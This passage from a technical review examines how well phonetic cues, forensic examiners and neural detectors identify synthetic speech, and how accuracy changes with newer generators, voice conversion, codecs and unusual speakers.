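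Keaton and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the five labels alone. Its EER averaged 17.3% across 50 random splits of the clips into training and test data. In one test, it caught 70% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of the real clips. A classifier using XLS-R features had an EER of 43%, and the three ASVspoof baselines ranged from 42% to 44%. Adding the label-based classifier improved every detector they tried.

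These comparisons overstate the value of the labels. The training set had only 731 clips, which is very few for a neural detector, and XLS-R features have worked far better with more training data. Also, 185 of the 466 fakes in LinguAS are human speech, either replayed recordings or impersonations of public figures, and a detector of synthetic speech should not be expected to flag an impersonation.

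Keaton and colleagues tested the five labels by leaving out one at a time. The AUC was 0.85 with all five, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 when they removed the linguists' judgements of pitch, pauses, bursts or breath. Without audio quality, it fell to 0.73, still well above the 0.5 of guessing. The other four labels were therefore informative together, but they mostly identified the same fakes as the audio-quality label and added little to a general impression that a clip sounded wrong. The audio-quality label may partly reflect microphones and replay equipment, and Keaton and colleagues point out that some fakes sound clean and some real recordings sound bad.

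Teaching people to listen for such features helps a little. Sun and colleagues describe a study in which undergraduates who took a short course on these features were unsure less often and improved their answers on clips they had been unsure about.

### Two forensic voice examiners

Forensic voice examiners combine trained listening with measurements and speaker-comparison software. When Malinka and colleagues ran their study, published in November 2026, only three people in the Czech Republic routinely did this work, and two of them took part. They first judged each sentence as real or synthetic by ear, without tools or reference recordings. In English, they recognised 94% of the sentences as synthetic in recordings made entirely with YourTTS, but 65% in those made with ElevenLabs. In Czech, the language of their casework, they recognised 84% and 63%, so unfamiliarity with English doesn't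 explain why they did worse on ElevenLabs.

The Czech average hides opposite results:

| Czech sentences judged correctly | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| YourTTS | 13 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| ElevenLabs | 4 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Examiner A took nearly all the ElevenLabs speech for real, while Examiner B suspected nearly everything was synthetic, including most of the real speech. If real and ElevenLabs sentences count equally, A was right 63% of the time and B 66%. They may have heard the differences about equally well but set very different thresholds for calling speech synthetic. Neither was highly certain of any wrong answer, and an examiner in a real case could have declined to decide.

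Forensic examiners' training helped mainly with recordings made entirely by ElevenLabs. On the English recordings of this kind, the examiners had an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.48 for 82 ordinary listeners. When only one of four sentences was synthetic and came from YourTTS, the ordinary listeners did better, scoring 0.90 to the examiners' 0.68.

Examiner A then analysed the 20 Czech recordings with the usual tools and a genuine reference for each speaker, knowing that some might be synthetic. The examiner flagged all four YourTTS clones and none of the four real recordings, but missed two of the four ElevenLabs clones, whose likelihood ratios fell within the range of the real recordings.

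Recordings with a single synthetic sentence were harder still. The software computes one likelihood ratio for the whole recording, so three real sentences can outweigh the synthetic one. All four such recordings with ElevenLabs speech received ratios in favour of the known speaker, and A flagged only one of them. The software also favoured the known speaker in a recording with one YourTTS sentence, with a ratio of 215, but A heard a flaw between 13 and 17 seconds and flagged it.

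The study shows that this failure happens, but it has too few recordings to estimate how often. Two misses in four cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93% for the miss rate, even if the cases are treated as a random sample of A's work. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since zero false alarms in four real recordings is compatible with a true rate of up to 60%. The results may not apply to newer clones, since the ElevenLabs ones date from 2024, or to other examiners, who may work differently.

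Still, one clear failure shows that a careful speaker comparison can miss a clone even when the examiner is looking for one. Malinka and colleagues recommend that examiners report the speaker's identity and the recording's origin as separate conclusions. They also say the examiner should call the origin inconclusive if no detector has been validated for conditions like those of the case.

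## How the cues hold up under newer generators, voice conversion and compression

A phonetic cue can fail because generators have improved, voice conversion has kept a human speaker's pitch, or compression has removed the relevant detail. It can also make a real person with an unusual voice seem synthetic. In a November 2026 study, the measurements that held up best over phone lines were too weak to judge single recordings. Neural detectors are much more accurate on familiar material, but in an October 2026 test, the best detector's equal error rate rose from 1.3% on the In-the-Wild dataset to 27.8% after neural compression.

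### Larger training sets and newer designs

Yang and colleagues found that Tacotron 2 and FastSpeech 2 raised pitch after voiceless consonants in words from their 24 hours of training speech, but hardly at all in other words. If the systems had memorised words, more training data would quickly remove this cue. At 160 words per minute, 24 hours contain about 230,000 words, so a word used once per million words has only a 21% chance of occurring. In the 100,000 hours used to train BASE TTS, the same word would occur about 960 times, and even a name used once per billion words would have a 62% chance of occurring. The pitch rise would then be missing only in extremely rare words, which most recordings don't contain.

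Newer designs also handle pitch differently. FastSpeech 2 has a separate pitch predictor, and preparing its training data blurs sudden jumps in pitch. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tests systems including Maya1, a language model that predicts the codes of an audio compressor. These codes represent pitch only implicitly. They come in three layers, with codes lasting about 83, 43 and 21 ms respectively. A 40 ms pitch jump covers about half a code in the coarsest layer and two in the finest, so the codes can represent it. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether Maya1 produces such jumps after the right consonants.

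Some cues are specific to one type of generator. For example, the pitch jumps in unit-selection speech occur where units are joined, so a generator that produces a whole sentence at once has no such jumps.

### Detectors on unseen TTS systems

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on Mandarin speech and on clones from two TTS systems and one voice converter. The detector combined XLS-R with an AASIST classifier. Its equal error rate was 0.8% on new speakers with the same three generators, but 24.8% on 326 clips that included speech from eight other TTS systems.

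Unfamiliar generators alone don't explain this gap. The same detector had EERs of 3.5% and 4.6% on two ASVspoof 2021 test sets, which are also in English and contain generators that weren't in its training data. The eight newer systems may be better, but most of them were closed or available only as demos, so the clips may also have differed in recording and selection. With so few clips, the 24.8% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

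Hong and colleagues inspected the errors by hand and attributed many of them to natural prosody and breathing in speech from diffusion systems. They did not measure either property, so this explanation is a guess.

Singh and colleagues generated 12,000 clips of everyday dialogue with three systems released in 2024 and 2025. The table shows the EERs of three published detector designs. The first uses features from Whisper, a speech recognition model.

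| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with MesoNet | 27.2% | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| XLS-R with SLS | 7.1% | 17.6% | 27.1% |
| XLS-R with AASIST | 9.2% | 19.6% | 23.3% |

An older design can be harder to detect than a newer one. MeloTTS builds on VITS, which dates from 2021, but it was the hardest of the three for both XLS-R detectors. The easiest was Dia2, a two-billion-parameter system that generates dialogue as the text arrives. With the threshold set so that only 1% of fakes would pass, XLS-R with SLS rejected 16% of real speech in the Dia2 test and 85% in the MeloTTS test.

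These figures need some caution because Singh and colleagues work for UncovAI, which sells a detector, and report F1 scores of 0.985 to 0.999 for their own product. They also don't describe the real recordings, which every EER depends on.

Neither team measured pitch, formants or consonants, so the two tests can't show which phonetic cues still work on these systems. The best evidence on that is Bhyravajjula and colleagues' finding that single fricatives from recent cloning systems remain easy to classify.

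Tests of ProSDD, a detector whose training included prosody, give more direct evidence. Its EER was 3.7% on EmoFake, a set of emotional voice conversions. Chen and Koppisetti (2026), in *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, tested it on speech from four newer TTS systems that can change emotion within a sentence. Its EER was 36.6% on the part of the test based on ESD, the acted speech collection also used to make EmoFake, and 54% to 57% on the other three parts. XLS-R with SLS, which has no prosody training, had a lower EER on all four parts, from 30.4% to 50.9%.

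Learning to predict prosody therefore gave ProSDD no visible advantage against these generators. The test was also harder because each ESD clip joins two separately recorded sentences. In two other parts of the test, ProSDD gave higher fake scores to real speech near such joins.

### Pitch copied from a human speaker

Because voice conversion can carry over a human speaker's pitch, a test set that mixes it with TTS limits any pitch cue, however well the cue works on TTS. Suppose that the cue separates TTS from real speech perfectly but gives converted speech the same scores as real speech. If v is the share of conversions among the fakes and e is the EER, the detector wrongly accepts a share v × (1 − e) of the fakes. At the equal-error threshold,

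e = v × (1 − e), so e = v ÷ (1 + v)

In the ASVspoof 2019 training data, two of the six generators are voice converters. If conversions make up a third of the fakes, the equal error rate can't fall below 25%. If they made up half, it couldn't fall below 33%.

Wang, Yi and colleagues' results on VCC2020, which contains only voice conversion, fit this expectation. Their detector performed close to chance when it used sound durations, but not when it used wav2vec features. The timing looked human, while other traces of processing remained. But the duration-based detector did just as badly on a Chinese dataset of partly fake recordings, so human timing may not be the only reason it failed.

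*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) measured the first formant (F1) in speech from each of the six ASVspoof 2019 generators. Average F1 was 666 Hz in real speech and 553 Hz across all the fakes, but 660 Hz for a converter that filters a human recording. This converter seems to have preserved some properties of the recording besides pitch.

A voice converter can't copy the intonation of the source speech if its task is to change it. In the angry speech that Nallaguntla and colleagues examined, both converters roughly matched the higher pitch range of real anger, but abrupt pitch changes distinguished their output from real speech. These changes were sharper in one system than in the other. Prosodic cues may therefore help detect emotional conversion even if they fail to detect conversion that keeps the original delivery.

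Voice quality is less predictable after conversion. Warren and colleagues note that conversions are usually noisier than cloned TTS, because background noise in the source recording passes through the system. Noise raises measured jitter, so a converted voice could seem rougher than a real one even if its vocal-fold vibration came from a person.

Comparison with a known speaker may work better for voice conversion, because a converted recording can have natural timing that belongs to the wrong person. In Hong and colleagues' test, speaker-verification software accepted the converter's clones as the target speaker 43% of the time, compared with 56% and 83% for clones from the two TTS systems. The lower rate is consistent with traces of the source speaker remaining in the converted speech, but the software compares the overall voice, and one converter can't represent all voice conversion.

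### Measured features on phone lines

A codec compresses audio for storage or transmission and then reconstructs it. Most codecs discard detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, which may include the detail a detector needs.

Sukhdeve and colleagues took 36 measurements of each recording:

- eight of the first two formants
- seven of prosody, including average f0, its variability, loudness and duration
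- eight linear-frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs), which summarise the shape of the spectrum
- thirteen power-normalised cepstral coefficients (PNCCs), a similar summary designed to resist noise.

On uncompressed ASVspoof 2019 recordings, 33 of the 36 measurements differed significantly between real and fake speech. But only four had an effect size above 0.5 on a scale equivalent to Cliff's delta, and all four described F1: its average, variability, bandwidth and ratio to F2. No other measurement exceeded 0.30. If a measurement's values for real and fake speech form bell curves of equal width, 0.30 corresponds to an EER of 39%, so each prosodic measurement was a poor detector on its own even before compression. The measurements summarized whole recordings, though, so they can't show how well the pitch of individual vowels would separate real from fake speech.

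Classifiers trained on the uncompressed recordings were tested on 181,566 recordings from ASVspoof 2021, divided equally among seven channels. A version of AASIST that works directly on the waveform was also tested. The table shows the equal error rates (EERs).

| Channel | Four F1 measurements | All 36 measurements | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 21.6% | 18.0% | 23.7% |
| G.722 (wideband) | 22.4% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
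| Opus (wideband) | 21.8% | 20.8% | 36.8% |
| G.711 A-law (telephone) | 23.1% | 25.0% | 23.9% |
| G.711 μ-law (telephone) | 25.0% | 28.1% | 24.5% |
| GSM (mobile phone) | 22.3% | 24.1% | 35.8% |
| Public telephone network | 21.6% | 31.1% | 46.7% |
| All seven | 22.9% | 23.5% | 30.7% |
| In-the-Wild | 34.7% | 50.0% | 37.6% |

The full set of measurements did better on wideband audio but worse on every telephone channel, and no better than chance on In-the-Wild. The extra measurements had helped the classifier fit the uncompressed training recordings in ways that didn't carry over. With compressed speech added to the training data, the full set's results varied by only about two percentage points across channels. Three of the added codecs were also in the test, so this doesn't show that the classifier would work on an unfamiliar codec.

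AASIST is a poor point of comparison in this test. Its EER rose from 1.7% on ASVspoof 2019 to 23.7% on the uncompressed part of ASVspoof 2021. Both test sets use the same 13 generators, so the increase can't be due to unfamiliar generators, which is the explanation Sukhdeve and colleagues give.

### Why a stable feature can be weak

A cue can be stable across channels without being accurate. A random number assigned to each recording, for example, would have an EER of 50% on every channel. F1 does better, but its distributions for real and fake speech overlap. Their means are 113 Hz apart, and the standard deviation within each group is about 74 Hz. If both distributions are normal, this gap of 1.5 standard deviations gives an EER of about 22%, and a codec that doesn't change the gap won't improve the EER or make it worse.

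To compare codecs, the researchers calculated how far each one moved a measurement, as a share of the original gap between real and fake speech:

loss = |change caused by the codec| ÷ |real average − fake average| × 100%

MP3 and AAC mostly shifted the measurements by 1% to 10% of the gap between real and synthetic speech, and the G.711 telephone codec shifted them by 13% to 51%. These percentages can overstate the harm. If a codec lowered F1 by 30 Hz in every recording, the two groups would remain just as far apart and the EER would not change, although a fixed threshold would then be wrong.

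The F1 measurements also probably don't describe mainly vowels. To roughly select voiced speech, the software averaged every frame in which it found formants within a broad range, but formant trackers can also return such values for noise and near-silence. F1 bandwidth is usually less than 100 Hz in a vowel, but it averaged 515 Hz in real recordings, so many frames probably contained no vowel.

The F1 cue may therefore partly reflect the known silence shortcut in ASVspoof 2019. This could also help explain why phone lines barely affected the cue, and why the converter that filters human recordings looked real. The shortcut can't easily explain the result on In-the-Wild, where the difference in silence is reversed. That reversal should have pushed the EER above 50%, but it was 34.7%. Measuring F1 only inside vowels would show how much of the cue comes from the vocal tract.

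### Pitch and consonants on the phone

Telephone channels affect some phonetic cues more than others. The narrowband channels in the table remove frequencies above 4 kHz. Much of the hiss of an "s" lies in that range, so these channels would remove part of the evidence that makes fricatives easy to classify.

Pitch should survive better. Warren and colleagues point out that people still hear the fundamental frequency when a filter has removed it, because the harmonics remain. Pitch-tracking software can also recover it from the spacing of the harmonics. But a consonant's effect on pitch lies in the first few cycles of the vowel, where trackers already make the most errors, and a noisy phone line would add more.

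Neural detectors also have trouble with heavy compression. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, heavy compression was common among the recordings that three detectors confidently misclassified. Listeners described some of the compressed real recordings as "missing depth", and the detectors responded to codec traces throughout these recordings.

### Neural codecs

A neural codec uses one network to turn speech into a short series of codes and another, the decoder, to rebuild the waveform. It can be used for calls on slow connections. Many recent speech generators use the same kind of decoder to turn the codes they predict into sound.

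Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, passed every real and fake clip in In-the-Wild through seven neural codecs. They also made versions with conventional codecs, chosen at random from MP3, AAC and Opus. The table shows the EERs of four of the seven detectors they tested. MMS-300M and XLS-R-2B are self-supervised speech models that other researchers had trained further for deepfake detection.

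| Detector | Original | Conventional, 48 kbit/s | Conventional, 12 kbit/s | Neural codecs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 43.0% | 43.7% | 51.5% | 38.3% |
| XLS-R with SLS | 7.5% | 9.9% | 27.4% | 25.4% |
| MMS-300M | 2.5% | 2.6% | 19.3% | 38.4% |
| XLS-R-2B | 1.3% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary compression hardly affected the best detector until the bit rate became very low. With neural codecs, its EER ranged from 7.6% to 43.6%, depending on the codec. Its average of 27.8% is still lower than the 34.7% that Sukhdeve and colleagues' F1 measurements had on the original clips, so a cue that barely changes is not necessarily the better choice under bad conditions.

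Abdullah and colleagues highlight MMS-300M, XLS-R-2B and a third detector, whose developers trained them with re-encoded real speech as examples of fakes, because it is easy to produce and resembles the output of codec-based generators. A detector trained this way can learn to treat codec traces as evidence of fakery, and then reject a genuine voice message that has passed through such a codec.

The mechanism is plausible, but the reported EERs combine false alarms with missed fakes, so they don't measure it directly. On In-the-Wild, the third detector had the lowest average EER of the seven under neural codecs, at 23.8%. The detectors with this training got worse by more partly because they were so accurate on the original clips.

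As a remedy, Abdullah and colleagues trained an XLS-R detector on pairs, each consisting of a recording and its re-encoded copy, with the same label for both. They penalised the network for representing the two differently:

total error = classification error + 0.7 × average difference between the two representations

When training included all seven codecs, the average EER under neural compression fell from 41.9% to 9.8% on the Fake-or-Real dataset. On In-the-Wild, it stayed at about 23.5%, but the EER on the original clips rose from 8.3% to 18.0%. On CodecFake+, a collection that includes speech from codec-based generators, the EER rose from 21.8% to 31.3%, compared with 3.7% for XLS-R-2B. On another collection of this kind, it fell from 29.4% to 23.1%. Making a detector ignore codec traces can thus remove evidence that helps it detect speech from codec-based generators.

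### Detecting an encoder is not detecting synthesis

A TTS system determines the sounds, timing and pitch, then its vocoder or codec decoder generates the waveform. In a phone call through a neural codec, a person supplies these and the codec generates only the waveform. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* argues that most neural detectors respond mainly to traces of waveform generation, and will stop working once neural codecs are common in ordinary communication.

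One study tested whether neural codecs cause detectors to mistake real speech for fake. It passed only the real recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 test set through the codecs and left the fakes alone. Recent detectors based on self-supervised models became much less accurate with every codec except the Descript Audio Codec. This tests false alarms more directly than re-encoding both groups, since the fakes and their scores did not change.

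The paper also describes earlier work in which neural codecs left such strong high-frequency patterns that a simple linear classifier recognised them about as well as deep networks did. Both kinds of classifier failed on unfamiliar data. A detector that relies on such patterns may therefore flag a real call or miss a fake made with a new decoder.

This is an argument for cues based on phonetic hypotheses. If a generator fails to raise pitch after an "s" in unfamiliar words, the error arises before the waveform exists. A person speaking through a codec still tenses the vocal folds, so the result should be the same before and after compression. In Fullwood and Monrose's work, vocoders given spectrograms of human speech introduced very little phonetic error, which partly supports this argument.

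But codecs that compress speech more heavily could do more damage. Mimi, one of the codecs Abdullah and colleagues used, encodes speech in 80 ms frames, twice as long as the pitch jump after a consonant. It may still encode the change within a frame, but that needs testing. Researchers can test a phonetic cue on encoded human speech the same way they test a neural detector, by still labelling the speech "real" and counting the false alarms.

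Researchers disagree about whether real speech passed through a neural codec should be labelled fake. In *HCFD*, Akhtar, Girish and Singh (2026) passed recordings of patients through seven neural codecs and labelled the results fake. Abdullah and colleagues passed other recordings through neural codecs and kept the original labels. Akhtar and colleagues' best detector was about 97% accurate on English recordings. If a clinic used such a codec for remote consultations, the same detector would classify most of its real patients' speech as fake.

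### Speakers who sound unusual

A detector's false-alarm rate can be much higher for some people than its average rate. Suppose its average scores for real and fake speech are two standard deviations apart, and the threshold is halfway between them. It would then wrongly reject 16% of real recordings. If about half of the variation in scores for real speech comes from lasting differences between speakers, someone whose usual score is 1.5 standard deviations closer to the fakes than the average for real speech would have about 76% of their recordings rejected. About one person in 59 would score at least that close to the fakes, and recording them again would seldom help.

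For pitch and voice quality, these would probably be people with monotone or hoarse voices, but Warren and colleagues did not test their detector separately on such speakers.

*FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) tested six other detectors on 21,855 clips of people who stutter. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged stuttered speech as synthetic more often than fluent speech. Stuttering changes the rhythm of speech through repeated syllables, long sounds and blocked pauses, so the result is consistent with detectors responding to timing. However, the stuttered speech came from podcasts, while the detectors were trained on real speech recorded in studios. Fluent clips from the same podcasts would be a fairer comparison.

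Akhtar and colleagues tested the detector AASIST on English recordings of people with depression, Alzheimer's disease and dysarthria, which is slurred speech caused by problems with muscle control. A version trained on a standard set of re-encoded speech classified 49%, 34% and 37% of the recordings correctly, respectively. Training on patients from the same collections raised accuracy to between 52% and 61%. The detector was unreliable for these patients, but we can't tell from accuracy alone how many of them it called fake. The results are also harder to interpret because every recording labelled "fake" was a real patient's speech after compression.

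### Strong emotion

Chen and Koppisetti measured false alarms when real speakers change emotion. They set each detector's threshold on speech with a steady emotion, then applied it to speech in which the emotion changed. On IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, the false-alarm rates of the detectors AASIST and RawNet2 rose by 19 to 24 percentage points.

Both detectors were already failing on this collection, with overall EERs of about 60%, so they probably rejected more than half of the steady speech as well. The direction of the change is more informative than the rejection rate. When speakers became more agitated, RawNet2's odds that the speech was fake rose about sevenfold compared with steady speech, and AASIST's rose about ninefold. When speakers calmed down, both odds roughly doubled. Agitation usually raises pitch and loudness, but the study did not separate their effects.

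Two other detectors, both based on XLS-R, instead gave real speech in IEMOCAP lower fake scores when the emotion changed. On real podcast speech, three detectors, including ProSDD, gave higher fake scores when the emotion changed. ProSDD's training on natural prosody evidently did not prevent some natural changes in delivery from raising its fake scores.

### Sex, age, accent and language

Yadav and colleagues used about 900,000 real recordings by volunteers to test for differences between groups of speakers. For instance, they compared American men and women in their twenties, using the same number of recordings from each group and the same fakes for both, so any difference in EER came from the real speech. For most of the six detectors, EER differed by the speaker's sex, age and accent.

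Two later papers, *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) and *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), summarise the finding on sex as a consistently higher false-alarm rate for men. *SCDF* (2025) also reports lower error rates for women. In that study, language significantly affected the scores of fake speech but not real speech.

Some detectors don't show such differences. The detector in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* showed no bias on real speakers of different ages, ethnicities and first languages, and its few false alarms were on recordings of much lower quality. With so few false alarms, though, there was little room for differences between groups. Sukhdeve and colleagues' F1 classifier makes many errors, but its EER was nearly the same for men (19.7%) and women (19.8%).

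Detectors may make uneven errors partly because they learn the voices in their training data. If some speakers occur mostly in fakes, a network can treat a similar voice as evidence that a clip is fake. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (Dar and Ross, 2026) measured how much a detector's output for a clip changed with the speaker identity presented alongside it. The change was 29 to 52 times larger for misclassified clips than for correctly classified ones. Part of this ratio may reflect uncertainty, because any influence can more easily shift the score of a borderline clip.

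Pitch cues depend on the speaker's language as well as the individual voice. In Mandarin, a syllable's pitch helps determine which word it is, so a normal range of pitch movement could look exaggerated by English standards. Consonants also affect pitch by different amounts in different languages. A threshold based on native English speakers could therefore misclassify a real speaker of another language, or someone with a strong accent, as synthetic.
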